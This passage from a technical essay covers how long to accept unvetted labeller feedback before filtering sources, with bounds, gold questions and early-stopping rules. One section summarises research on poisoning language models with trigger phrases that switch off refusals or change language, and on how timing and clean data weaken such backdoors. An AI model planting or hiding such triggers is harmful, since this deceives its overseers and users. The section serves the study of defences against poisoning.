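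In another remedy, Igl and colleagues trained a fresh network to copy the damaged one's answers on the training images. The fresh network became as accurate as one that had never been damaged. This worked because the damaged network had classified almost all of those images correctly. If a sorter swapped two categories, a network trained to copy its answers would learn the same mistake.

Agents that learn by trial and error can also depend too heavily on their early experience. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) attribute this to over-fitting from training repeatedly on a small but growing store of experience. Periodically resetting part of the network improved performance on Atari games and simulated movement tasks. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that later researchers have moved from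 this explanation towards measurable changes in the network, such as units that stop responding and weights that grow too large. Under the newer explanation, even perfectly reliable early feedback could leave a network less able to learn. This loss of learning ability was probably not the main cause of harm in Igl and colleagues' photograph experiments, where networks with nearly useless early features still learned well later.

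The lasting harm from early bad feedback also depends on the type of learner. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) finds critical periods in a much simplified network and shows that they become more pronounced with more layers. A naive Bayes sorter like the one Lockhart and colleagues used has no layers of features to damage, so it should be much less vulnerable.

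### The timing of poisoned data

Research on *data poisoning*, in which someone plants training examples to create a hidden behaviour, tests the effect of timing more directly. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models to show certain behaviours only when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. They placed the poisoned examples at the beginning of fine-tuning, at the end or throughout.

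Poisoned examples worked best when they were spread throughout the training data. Placing them at the end worked about as well if there were at least 100. Placing them at the beginning mostly failed because the harmless examples that followed gradually removed the effect, and after 100,000 harmless examples the trigger almost never worked. In one comparison, however, twenty poisoned examples were enough at the beginning but not at the end, and Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this.

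The effect faded more slowly in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. The researchers poisoned the training data of Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. They introduced the poison about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through or near the end. With the same learning rate, the model learned the behaviour after about four poisoned batches each time. Further pretraining on clean data weakened the trigger only gradually.

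Examples that directly contradicted the poison worked much faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples reduced the trigger's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. For a sorter that confuses tech failures with access requests, a few dozen verified emails of those two types would probably help more than hundreds about billing.

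Not all planted behaviours disappear so easily. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated two attacks from an earlier study of pretraining and notes that such attacks often survived the later stages of training in that study. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) derives that when poison makes up a steady share of the data, its influence grows as a power of training time. A confused source who stays in the pool for the whole burn-in period is more like this case than like a single early batch.

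In the experiments where early damage faded, the researchers made sure that the later data was clean. A filter that has learned to discount feedback from reliable staff makes the later data worse, so these results don't show whether a feedback-retrain loop would recover.

### Preventive measures and what they cost

Nobody seems to have tested how well these measures work during a burn-in period, so the estimates below use the mailbox example. They assume that three of the five people are confused, that the burn-in period includes 100 tech failures and 100 access requests, and that the sorter counts labels.

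A verified seed set can make the correct labels the majority again. Of the 100 labels on tech failures, 60 are wrong and 40 are right, so adding 21 verified tech failures would put the correct label ahead. Once the correct labels were ahead in both swapped categories, the filter would drop the confused staff. The team doesn't know in advance which categories people will confuse, so it would have to verify 21 emails in each of the four, or 84 in all. If the burn-in period were five times as long, the team would have to verify 404 emails. Counting each verified email ten times would reduce the original 21 per category to three, but the sorter would then depend heavily on the wording of a few emails.

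Gold questions need fewer verified answers because they test people directly, without the sorter. Suppose everyone answers the same eight questions, two from each category. A person who swaps two categories gets four wrong. Someone who is right 95% of the time would get four or more wrong less than once in 2,000 tests. This takes eight verified emails and forty answers from staff, about a sixth of one round's work if each person labels 47 emails per round. The team can use emails from the seed set, as long as the staff have not seen the verified labels. But gold questions only identify the confused people, so the sorter still learns the swap unless the team acts on the results before training on those people's labels.

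Capping any one source's share guards against a different danger, a single person labeling most of a category. Suppose one confused colleague labels 60 of the 100 tech failures and four reliable people label ten each. With a cap of 20 labels per person in each category, the correct labels outnumber his 40 to 20. However, the person who handles most tech failures may well know the most about them, and the cap would discard 40 of the best labels. Counting each of his labels as a third would limit his influence equally and keep the variety of his examples. A cap doesn't protect against three confused people who each stay below it, or one person with three accounts.

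A cap set as a percentage of the data can also be too high. Souly and colleagues found that 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to plant a trigger in GPT-3.5 Turbo, whether the training set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. In the larger set, a 1% cap would allow one source 1,000 examples. The correct examples don't counteract the poisoned ones because none of them contains the trigger. Someone could do the same in the mailbox by mislabeling only the emails that mention one supplier. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that adding clean examples can even strengthen the effect of poisoned ones, which in its experiments taught a language model a persona. This could happen with 600 poisoned examples in the training data when the added clean examples were of the same kind. When the clean examples were general instructions instead, the model almost never showed the persona. It is therefore safer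 to limit the number of labels per source, separately for each category, than to limit the source's share of all the data.

Smaller updates reduce how much each piece of feedback changes the learner. When Souly and colleagues cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time rose from 20 to 90. Good feedback also changes the learner less, so the learner needs longer to become accurate enough to judge its sources. Small updates can't correct a wrong majority either, because the sorter would still learn the swap, but later.

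Another precaution is to make fewer passes through the burn-in feedback. In *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove that a simple network first fits the correct labels and only later memorises the wrong ones. Their proof assumes that fewer than half the labels in each category are wrong, so it doesn't apply when three out of five people are confused. Stopping early can also be a mistake when most labels are right. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026), networks learned to tell cats from dogs, but a fifth of their training images were pictures of cars with random labels. The larger networks performed best on test images after fitting every random label.

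Withholding feedback until its source has a score keeps bad labels out of the learner, but the sorter doesn't improve in the meantime. Gold questions make the wait much shorter. The five staff could answer their eight questions on the first day, and the team could then release the stored feedback of those who passed. This is close to a qualification test and makes a burn-in period mostly unnecessary. Testing is harder with thousands of occasional users, who may each send only a few corrections and have no reason to take a test. The team can at least record the source of every label, which takes little extra work and lets them retrain without a source that later turns out to be bad.

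## Setting the length by how much evidence each source needs

Each extra round of burn-in lets in more unexamined feedback, so a team will want to start filtering as soon as it can judge its sources. The length of burn-in is better measured by the number of judgments from each source than by weeks or rounds, because after a month a full-time member of staff may have labelled hundreds of emails and an occasional helper only four.

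### A bound on the number of judgments

Suppose reliable sources agree with the sorter at one rate and unreliable sources at a rate lower by g. If every source's score is within g/2 of its expected value, every reliable source scores above every unreliable one. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how often luck will spoil this. For an average of n independent results between 0 and 1, the chance of being off by t or more is at most 2e^(−2nt²). With t = g/2 and M sources, the chance that at least one score is off by that much is at most 2Me^(−ng²/2). Keeping this below δ requires

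n ≥ 2 ln(2M/δ)/g²

judgments from each source.

The table below applies the bound to perfect and random sources in a pool of five, with δ = 5%. The last column converts the result into rounds of Lockhart and colleagues' Newsgroups experiment, at about 47 messages per source per round.

| Sorter's accuracy | Gap g | Judgments per source | Newsgroups rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.10 | 1,060 | 23 |
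| 50% | 0.25 | 170 | 4 |
| 85% | 0.60 | 30 | 1 |

The experiment had nine rounds of feedback, so if the sorter had stayed at 35%, it would have ended long before the team had enough evidence. Because the gap is squared, improving the sorter shortens the wait far more than collecting answers faster does. Finer distinctions take longer. Telling apart two colleagues who are right 90% and 60% of the time takes 184 judgments per colleague with the 85% sorter and 6,623 with the 35% one.

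The number of sources has a much smaller effect on how many judgments each one needs. At a gap of 0.6, each source needs 30 judgments in a pool of five and 43 in a pool of fifty. But fifty people sharing the same flow of messages would each get fewer than five per round, so collecting 43 judgments from each would take ten rounds.

Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any results between 0 and 1, so its bound on the number of judgments is conservative. For four perfect sources and one random one, an exact calculation gives 12 judgments instead of 30 with the 85% sorter, and about 480 instead of 1,060 with the 35% sorter. The bound is also higher than necessary when good and bad sources are both right most of the time, because their scores then fluctuate less. Awasthi and colleagues studied a setting where good labellers are wrong on at most a share ε of items and bad ones on at least 4ε.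 The number of questions per labeller in that setting grows in proportion to 1/ε, so it doubles when both error rates are halved, whereas under Hoeffding's bound it would quadruple.

These counts are also based on a filter cut-off halfway between the two groups, which is 0.55 for the 85% sorter. Lockhart and colleagues' threshold of 0.3 is only 0.05 above the expected score of a random source with four categories. Under the bound, keeping such a source below 0.3 takes 1,060 judgments, however accurate the sorter is. A team that has estimated its sorter's accuracy on verified emails can set the cut-off at the midpoint and avoid most of that wait.

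### What the bound takes for granted

The biggest assumption is that the learner's accuracy stays constant, even though a burn-in period is partly meant to raise it. Hoeffding's inequality still holds if the expected agreement changes from one answer to the next, but the score then reflects the average over the whole period. If the sorter's accuracy over four rounds is 35%, 55%, 75% and 85%, the average gap between perfect and random sources is 0.375, and the bound requires 76 judgments. In the last round alone, the gap is 0.6, so only 30 judgments are needed and the round supplies 47. In this example, the team could discard the scores from the first three rounds and still have enough evidence.

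The answers must also be independent. Forty-seven emails from one long conversation, all filed the same way, are closer to one judgment than to 47. The sources must be given tasks of similar difficulty, too. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (Abraham, Alonso and colleagues, 2014) analysed 250,000 answers by 3,000 workers on Microsoft's internal crowdsourcing platform, treating the majority answer to each question as correct. Good and bad workers differed very little on easy questions and substantially on harder ones. Labels on fifty obvious emails are therefore weaker evidence of someone's reliability than labels on fifty harder ones.

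Nor does the bound protect against anything except luck, so it is no help when the sorter shares a colleague's misconception.

### How many gold questions to ask

In the bound, gold questions are equivalent to a sorter that is always right, so the gap between perfect and random sources is 0.75 and each source needs 19 questions. When the sorter is right 35% of the time, one gold question is worth about 56 ordinary judgments. But answering gold questions leaves people less time for real work.

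Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best balance for tasks where people estimate a number, such as a price. Each person answers ℓ items, of which k are gold questions. In their simplest model, an answer is the true value plus a personal bias plus random noise with variance σ². The team scores people first, taking each person's average error on the gold questions as their bias. It then subtracts the biases and averages the corrected answers to each real item. The expected squared error is

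(σ²/r)(1 + 1/k),

where r is the number of people who answer each real item. Extra gold questions reduce the term 1/k, because the team knows the biases better. They also reduce r, which is proportional to ℓ − k, so fewer answers go into each average.

For ℓ = 100, the table compares the error with what the team would get if it already knew everyone's bias and used all 100 answers on real items.

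| Gold questions | Real items | Error relative to known biases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 2.02 |
| 4 | 96 | 1.30 |
| 9 | 91 | 1.22 |
| 25 | 75 | 1.39 |
| 50 | 50 | 2.04 |

For someone who gives 100 answers, nine gold questions is the best choice, and one is about as bad as fifty. The optimum is roughly √ℓ, where ℓ is the number of answers, so someone who answers four times as many items needs only about twice as many gold questions. If people also differ in how erratic they are, the team has to estimate that too. In this "bias-variance" model, the term 1/k, where k is the number of gold questions, becomes 3/k when the numbers of answers are large, and the optimum for 100 answers rises to 15.

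The team can use fewer gold questions if it estimates the biases and the true values together, because people's answers to the real items then also help to estimate their biases. The best number is about ℓ/√n, where ℓ is the number of answers each person gives and n is the number of real items. With 100 answers per person and 2,500 items, that is two gold questions. As n grows, the best number falls to one. The team still needs that one because it can't tell from the other answers alone whether the crowd is guessing ten dollars too low or the goods are really ten dollars cheaper.

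This saving depends on having the right model. When Liu, Steyvers and Ihler simulated people with biases but analysed their answers with a model that assumed no bias, the joint method needed almost half of each person's answers to be on gold questions. It also had clearly higher error than the method that scores people first, and that method's best number of gold questions still followed the square-root rule.

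They also tested the rules on real answers. In one dataset, 155 students estimated the prices of 80 household items. In the other, 386 people predicted the points difference in 245 American football games, and professional bookmakers' figures were used as the true values. The rules predicted the number of gold questions well for the football data. They predicted too few for the prices, but this raised the error only slightly. The students all tended to guess too low, and comparing their answers with one another would not have revealed this shared bias.

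The proofs cover numerical estimates with Gaussian noise, not choices among categories. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, the three researchers reply that they also found a square-root rule for a standard model of categories when people are scored first, but they give no proof there. One reviewer objected that everyone in the analysis has the same number of items, while on most crowdsourcing sites a few people do many tasks and most do very few.

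The rule is also meant to minimise the error of averaged answers, not to filter sources, so it doesn't guarantee that the team will identify a bad one. In the Newsgroups experiment, each source labelled about 420 messages over nine rounds, for which the rule would give about 20 gold questions. Hoeffding's bound gives a similar number, 19, but this is a coincidence because the bound depends on the gap, not on how much work each source does.

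### One length for everyone

A fixed burn-in period resembles *explore-then-commit*, a strategy for bandit problems, in which a gambler chooses among several slot machines with unknown payouts. Under this strategy, he tries each machine a set number of times, then plays the best performer from then on. A short trial may leave him with the wrong machine, but lengthening it wastes more money on bad ones.

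Suppose a team has 10,000 emails to label and two candidates for the job, one more accurate than the other by Δ. Each labels m emails, someone checks them, and the better performer gets all the rest. Compared with using the better candidate throughout, the expected number of extra mistakes is

Δ × [m + (10,000 − 2m) × chance of choosing the wrong person].

By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of choosing the wrong candidate is at most e^(−mΔ²). If we use this bound in place of the true chance, the best trial length is about ln(10,000 × Δ²)/Δ², which is 23 emails per candidate when Δ = 0.6 and 460 when Δ = 0.1. The table shows what happens if the team picks the wrong one of these two lengths. The better candidate is right 90% of the time, and the other is right 30% of the time (Δ = 0.6) or 80% (Δ = 0.1).

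| Emails in each person's trial | Extra mistakes if Δ = 0.6 | Extra mistakes if Δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 14 | 170 |
| 460 | 276 | 46 |

The best length depends on Δ, which the team doesn't know until it has run the trial. A burn-in period has the same problem, and it is worse because g depends on the learner as well as the sources. Committing is less final in PRUNE than for the gambler, because PRUNE keeps scoring the sources it has rejected. But if the team stops emailing people it has rejected, it gets no more evidence about them.

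A single length for every source also has to be long enough to judge the hardest one. A colleague who picks labels at random may be obvious after a dozen emails, but the team keeps training on his labels until it has enough evidence about a colleague who is merely careless.

### Ending the period source by source

A system can instead use the evidence about each source to decide when to stop evaluating it. Abraham and colleagues call this adaptive exploration, and its main advantage is that the system can drop poor performers early. Their version, for building sets of gold questions cheaply, did significantly better in simulations than giving all workers equal amounts of work.

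Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2009), in *Efficiently Learning the Accuracy of Labeling Sources for Selective Sampling*, introduced a rule of this kind called IEThresh. It builds on Kaelbling's interval estimation algorithm, which, as *Interval-based Techniques* explains, computes a confidence interval for each action's chance of success and chooses the action with the highest upper end. An action can earn a high upper end by succeeding often or by having been tried so rarely that it might still be good. IEThresh treats asking a particular source as an action:

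1. Credit every source with one right answer and one wrong one, so that nobody starts with an empty record.
2. Choose an item whose label would be useful, such as one the classifier is unsure about.
3. Calculate each source's upper bound, m + t × s/√n. Here m is the share of answers that matched the majority, s is the standard deviation of those results (each 1 or 0), n is the number of answers, and t comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for small samples.
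4. Ask every source whose bound is at least ε times the highest bound in the pool.
5. Take the majority vote of their answers, update each source's record according to whether it agreed, and return to step 2.

*A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) gives the formula and the starting values. The table shows an example with 95% intervals and ε = 0.9. The highest bound is 1.03, so the cut-off is 0.92.

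| Agreed with the majority | Share, including starting values | Upper bound | Asked next time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 0.88 | 0.97 | Yes |
| 40 of 50 | 0.79 | 0.90 | No |
| 30 of 50 | 0.60 | 0.73 | No |
| 8 of 10 | 0.75 | 1.03 | Yes |

Two of these sources have agreed with the majority 80% of the time, but IEThresh asks only the one with the shorter record. If that source continues at the same rate until it reaches 40 of 50, its bound falls to 0.90 and the cut-off falls to 0.88, so IEThresh asks both. It still doesn't ask the source with 30 of 50. IEThresh doesn't need a burn-in period set in advance, because all the bounds are equal at the start and it asks every source.

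Donmez and colleagues report that IEThresh reached a given accuracy with less than half as many questions as asking every source, and less than a third as many as choosing sources at random. They measured these savings on datasets such as one of edible and poisonous mushrooms, and the savings may be smaller on other data.

Small details of the rule can change which sources are kept. The code of scikit-activeml, a software library for choosing which items to label, adds 1 to every bound before applying ε. In the example, this lowers the effective cut-off to 0.82, so the source with 40 of 50 stays in.

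The bounds are also unreliable for very short records. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* notes that intervals based on Student's t are satisfactory for most purposes only above some sample size, which varies with the setting. Under IEThresh's formula, a source with no answers has an upper bound of 5.0, even though accuracy can't exceed 1.0. If that source joined a pool whose highest bound was 0.97, the rule would select only the newcomer for the first twelve items. The newcomer would then always agree with the majority, because its vote would be the only one. A team could prevent this by always asking at least three sources.

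*Learning to Predict the Wisdom of Crowds* (Ertekin, Hirsh and Rudin, 2012) reports another fault in IEThresh, which can make it perform substantially worse when it starts with four gold questions. If right answers count as 1 and wrong answers as 0, a source that gets all four right has a standard deviation of zero, so its bound is 1. A source that gets three right has a bound of 1.55, and with ε = 0.9 the rule would drop the perfect source and keep the other. Crediting every source with one right and one wrong answer fixes this example, since the bounds become 1.22 for the perfect source and 1.16 for the other. Ertekin and colleagues instead suggest using an interval designed for counts of right and wrong answers.

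CrowdSense queries the two highest-scoring sources and one chosen at random, then adds more until the vote is clear. A source that has agreed with the others on a of c answers scores (a + K)/(c + 2K). With K = 10, a source that agreed on three of four answers scores 0.54, and one that agreed on 75 of 100 scores 0.71. K works as a gradual burn-in period because it keeps all the scores close to one half until the records are long enough to separate them. Setting K to zero made the early scores erratic. On the dataset shown, it also gave significantly lower accuracy than K = 10 while using more votes. K = 100 gave the highest accuracy but used the most votes.

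On four datasets with 11 or 13 sources each, CrowdSense was more accurate than IEThresh for the same number of votes. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority of the whole crowd, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better at finding sources who are right when the majority is wrong.

### Committing once the estimates are precise enough

Zheng, Scott and Deng (2010) use an exploration period of adaptive length, followed by a fixed choice of sources. Their method, IEAdjCost, is for sources that charge different prices. It explores with the same upper bounds as IEThresh. When a chosen share of the sources have confidence intervals narrower than a limit, typically between 0.2 and 0.4, it looks for the cheapest combination of sources that is accurate enough. If it finds one, it uses only those sources from then on.

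The burn-in period then ends without anyone having to guess the gap. With a limit of 0.2, a source that agrees 90% of the time needs about 38 answers and one that agrees 60% of the time needs about 95, because results near 50% vary more. With a limit of 0.4, the 90% source needs only 12. A narrow interval isn't always necessary. If the team wants people who are right at least 70% of the time, it can reject someone who is right 20% of the time long before it knows their accuracy to within ten points. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* calls the number of settings the user must choose a major disadvantage of IEAdjCost.

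IEThresh and IEAdjCost both assume that a source's accuracy never changes. SFilter, another method in the survey, lets each source's accuracy drift by small random steps. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) considers annotators' mood and fatigue when choosing whom to ask. It also reviews work that asks annotators how confident they are in each answer, which could give a team more evidence per judgment. These confidence ratings are usually reliable, but unskilled annotators, who are the most important to identify, tend to overestimate themselves.

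### Checking the evidence as it arrives

A team that checks its scores repeatedly needs to allow for the extra chances of being misled. A 95% interval contains the true value 95% of the time if the team looks once, after a number of answers it chose beforehand. If the team looks after every round and acts the first time an interval crosses the cut-off, an unlucky streak at any point can cause a wrong decision.

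The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted chance of error among the checks. With five sources, a gap of 0.6 and a check after each of nine rounds, this raises Hoeffding's bound from 30 judgments to 42, but it lets each source leave the burn-in period at a different time. After one round of 47 answers, the margin of error is 0.28 either way. With the 85% sorter and a cut-off of 0.55, a perfect source that scores the expected 0.85 is above the cut-off even at the bottom of its range (0.57), so the team can trust it. A random source that scores the expected 0.25 is below the cut-off even at the top of its range (0.53), so the team can drop it. A colleague who is right 60% of the time has an expected score of 0.53, and the team may have to keep collecting her answers throughout the experiment. A wrong decision about a source so close to the cut-off usually does little harm, so the team can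 set a maximum length for the burn-in period and then decide by the score.

*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* derives confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid however often someone checks them. A team can therefore check after every answer without planning the number of checks in advance.

If the team can state the agreement rates it expects, the sequential probability ratio test needs fewer answers on average than a test with a fixed number. With the 85% sorter, a perfect source agrees 85% of the time and a random one 25% of the time. Each agreement adds ln(0.85/0.25) = 1.22 to a running total, and each disagreement adds ln(0.15/0.75) = −1.61. The team accepts the source when the total reaches 4.6 and rejects it at −4.6, which limits the chances of accepting a random source and of rejecting a perfect one to about 1% each. Four agreements in a row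 are enough to accept a source, and three disagreements in a row to reject it. The test takes about six answers on average, half as many as the exact calculation gives for a fixed-length test. With the 35% sorter, it takes about 190 instead of 480.

This test requires knowing the sorter's accuracy, which changes during a burn-in period. If the team sets the test for an 85% accurate sorter while its accuracy is still 35%, a perfect source will disagree with the sorter about two thirds of the time, and the test will usually reject her within a few answers. Any rule that stops early and relies on agreement with the learner has this weakness, because it makes its quickest decisions when the learner is least accurate. A team could guard against this by accepting everyone until the sorter passes a check on verified emails, then starting to count each source's judgments.

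## Setting the length by watching the learner

A team can learn little about a source from even a long record of its answers if the sorter checking them can't tell tech failures from access requests. The team can therefore decide when to end the burn-in period by watching the sorter, accepting everyone's feedback until the sorter is accurate enough to help check answers and stopping before it learns the errors in that feedback. Researchers face a similar choice when they decide how long to warm up a neural network, and most of the evidence comes from their work on fixed datasets.

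### Why a learner improves and then gets worse

Kamabattula, Devarajan and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Training Stop Point with Noisy Labeled Data*, trained a network on small photographs from ten categories, with random wrong labels on half of the photographs. The network's accuracy on new photographs peaked at 75.9%, then fell to 48.8% by the end of 200 passes through the data.

Lin and Bradic (2021), in *Learning to Combat Noisy Labels via Classification Margins*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs with a fifth of the labels wrong. They tracked the *memorisation ratio*, the share of wrongly labelled images for which the network predicts the wrong label it was given. For about 20 passes, accuracy on new images rose and the memorisation ratio fell, so the network increasingly named the right animal even where the label was wrong. Accuracy then levelled off for about 20 passes.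 After that, the network memorised more and more of the wrong labels and its accuracy dropped.

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* explains this order with a simplified model, in which each example contains a signal shared by its whole category plus its own random detail. Most labels are correct, and early in training they all move the network towards the shared signal, so it learns the signal without fitting the wrong labels. Once the network fits the correct labels, they have less effect on training. The wrong labels still have a large effect, and the network can fit them only by using the random detail, which doesn't help with new examples. In an experiment with photographs of aeroplanes and cars, the network similarly relied first on features such as wings and outlines, and later on bits of background.

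At the end of the first stage in this model, the network agrees with every correct training label and disagrees with every wrong one. A source's rate of agreement with a sorter in that state would be close to the source's true accuracy. If the team starts filtering much earlier, it penalises people for the sorter's mistakes. By much later, the sorter may have memorised wrong labels and become less accurate on new emails.

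### Rules for when to stop

The rules below use different signals to find the end of the useful stage.

| Rule | Signal | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Validation peak | Accuracy on verified examples stops rising | Verified examples kept out of training |
| Training plateau | Agreement with the training labels rises more slowly | Only the training data |
| Prestopping | Memorisation precision and recall cross | True labels, or an approximation from verified examples or a known error rate |
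| Label Wave | Predictions stop settling down and start changing more | Only the training data |

To find the **validation peak**, the team tests the learner on verified examples after each pass and keeps the most accurate version. *On the Role of Label Noise* supports this practice, because the exact end of the first stage depends on quantities that nobody can calculate for real data. Verifying the examples takes labour, and the team then can't use them for training.

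**Training plateau.** Lin and Bradic end the warm-up at the validation peak if they have verified examples. Otherwise, they end it when the network's agreement with all the training labels, right and wrong, starts to rise more slowly. They reason that the network has by then learned most of what it can from the correct labels. Both rules gave a warm-up of 30 passes on a dataset with ten categories and 40% wrong labels. On a harder dataset, with a hundred categories and 60% wrong labels, the validation peak gave 50 passes and the plateau gave 40.

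Kamabattula and colleagues automated the search for the plateau with a rule called AutoTSP. It adds up the changes in training accuracy over blocks of five to seven passes and finds the point where they become smaller than average. In eight tests with a large network, it picked the best pass four times and came within two percentage points of the best accuracy in the other four. Because the average covers the whole run, anyone using the rule must finish training and then go back to a saved version of the model.

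**Prestopping.** Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?*, count a label as memorised if it matches the network's most common prediction for that example over the last ten passes. They then define two measures:

- memorisation precision = correct labels memorised ÷ all labels memorised
- memorisation recall = correct labels memorised ÷ all correct labels

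Precision falls as the network memorises wrong labels, and recall rises as it learns more of the correct ones. Song and colleagues propose stopping where the two cross. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 labels, of which 600 are correct.

| Point in training | Labels memorised | Of these, correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 300 | 294 | 98% | 49% |
| Crossing | 600 | 540 | 90% | 90% |
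| Late | 900 | 590 | 66% | 98% |

The two fractions have the same numerator, so they are equal when the network has memorised as many labels as there are correct ones. A team that knows 40% of its labels are wrong can therefore approximate the crossing by stopping when the network disagrees with 40% of all the labels. Song and colleagues compared this rule with stopping at the validation peak, using 1,000 verified images. The validation peak generally gave better results, and they suggest that stopping slightly earlier would improve the error-rate rule.

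Results from Kamabattula and colleagues also suggest that the crossing can come too late. On the photographs with half the labels wrong, the error-rate rule stopped close to the crossing, at 86% precision and 89% recall, and the network's accuracy was 70.7%. Accuracy was highest, at 75.9%, on an earlier pass with 95% precision and 80% recall. After that pass, the extra wrong labels the network learned hurt accuracy more than the extra correct ones helped. A team has to verify some labels anyway to estimate the error rate, and it could use the same examples to look for the validation peak.

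After the stopping point, Prestopping trains the network only on the labels the network has memorised, and it updates this selection as training continues. The stopping point therefore ends a warm-up and begins filtering, although the method filters individual labels rather than sources.

**Label Wave.** Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, use a signal that needs neither verified examples nor an error rate. Their method works as follows:

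1. After each pass, predict a category for every training example and count the predictions that differ from those of the previous pass.
2. Average this count over the last few passes.
3. If the average is the lowest so far, save a copy of the network.
4. If the average has failed to reach a new low for a set number of passes in a row, stop and return to the last saved copy.

In the invented example below, the average covers three passes, and the method stops after two passes without a new low. The counts for passes 2 and 3 were 900 and 600.

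| Pass | Predictions changed | Three-pass average | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 420 | 640 | Save |
| 5 | 300 | 440 | Save |
| 6 | 330 | 350 | Save |
| 7 | 270 | 300 | Save |
| 8 | 360 | 320 | Wait |
| 9 | 450 | 360 | Stop and return to pass 7 |

Averaging smooths out brief rises such as the one at pass 6, where the count went up but the average still fell. In Yuan and colleagues' data, the correlation between the count and test accuracy was −0.86 without averaging and −0.96 with a three-pass average.

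Predictions change a lot at first because the network is still improving, and less as it settles on the common patterns. When it starts to fit wrong labels, its predictions for other examples become unstable. Yuan and colleagues found that, after this turning point, the network could no longer predict more than half of the correctly labelled examples consistently over eight passes. The number of changed predictions falls again once the network has memorised most of the labels, so the method has to stop training at the first low point, not the lowest.

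Label Wave came close to the best possible stopping point in most tests. With ten categories of photographs and 40% of the labels wrong at random, it chose a network with 81.6% accuracy, while the best pass reached 81.8%. Choosing by accuracy on held-out examples gave 80.3% with 5% of the data held out and 77.4% with 30%. Label Wave did better partly because it holds no data out and can train on all of it. It also came within about half a percentage point of the best accuracy on photographs with real human labeling errors and on news articles.

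If few labels are wrong or other safeguards prevent memorisation, the predictions may never become unstable, so the method may not find a good stopping point. Yuan and colleagues point out that stopping early may be unnecessary in those cases. None of their tests used a fixed swap between categories.

### How much the exact length matters

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) varied the length of a warm-up in *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*. Their method, CANOLA, repairs wrong labels in a dataset. It trains two networks on all the labels for a warm-up, then continues training one of them only on labels that appear correct. The researchers tested it on aerial images and news articles that a language model had labelled, so the errors were more realistic than random ones.

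A warm-up of about 15 to 20 passes worked best. The networks' predictions were unstable with fewer passes, and the results got worse with more, which the researchers attribute to memorisation. They still describe CANOLA as robust to a wide range of settings, so a small error in the warm-up length may not affect the results much.

Lin and Bradic had earlier found that warm-ups of 30 and 40 passes worked equally well on photographs in ten categories. This fits their account of training, in which memorisation stays low for a while after accuracy levels off. A team may therefore have a range of acceptable warm-up lengths.

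None of these numbers is a sensible default for another system. In the model from *On the Role of Label Noise*, halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps in the first stage. When Lin and Bradic lowered the learning rate during training, at pass 75, their network suddenly memorised many more wrong labels.

A well-timed warm-up also doesn't guarantee that the network trained after it will judge labels accurately. CANOLA trains this network on the labels that appear correct. When Nguyen and colleagues corrected the news labels using only its predictions, the share of wrong labels rose slightly, from 19.0% to 20.1%. The full method trains the network further, allowing for how often each category is mistaken for another, and changes the labels gradually. It reduced the share of wrong labels to 16.3%.

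### When the errors form a pattern

Stopping early works because the learner picks up common patterns before it memorises exceptions. But a confused source's mistakes also form a pattern. Song and colleagues found that their network memorised wrong labels earlier in training when the labels always pointed to one particular category than when they were spread evenly over all categories.

Kamabattula and colleagues trained a network on photographs in a hundred categories and checked which labels it had learned by the training pass on which it was most accurate. When half the labels were wrong at random, 96% of the learned labels were correct. When 40% were wrong and each wrong label named the next category in the list, only 72% were correct, so even the best stopping point came after the network had learned many of the errors.

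Prestopping did better on a similar problem. Although 40% of the original labels were wrongly set to the next category, more than 94% of its selected labels were correct after it had continued training on them. A filter can therefore recover after the learner has started to learn a consistent error, provided that correct labels outnumber wrong ones in each category.

These experiments are a fair guide to the mailbox if the team assigns emails at random, because one confused colleague's errors will then be spread across all kinds of tech failures, like the errors Song and colleagues created.

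Now suppose the confused colleague handles every email about the company's VPN, and files them all under "Access request" when they are really tech failures. None of these emails has a correct label, so the sorter can learn "VPN means access request" as early as any correct rule. Its agreement with the labels will rise and its predictions will settle, just as they would if the rule were correct, so neither the training plateau nor Label Wave could reveal the problem. Accuracy on verified emails could, but only if some of those emails mention the VPN.

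### From repeated passes to new feedback

All these studies trained a network repeatedly on the same examples, while a feedback-retrain loop receives new examples in every round. The team must therefore choose both how many passes to make through the data in each round and how many rounds to run before filtering begins.

Memorisation depends mainly on how many times the sorter trains on the same emails. If it trains on each email only once, it has little opportunity to memorise individual wrong labels. Later rounds then bring in a similar mix of right and wrong labels, and the random errors tend to cancel out. Accuracy may rise and level off without later falling, so the team can't rely on a drop to detect that the burn-in period has gone on too long. Extra rounds would still do some harm, because the sorter would keep training on errors that a filter could have removed.

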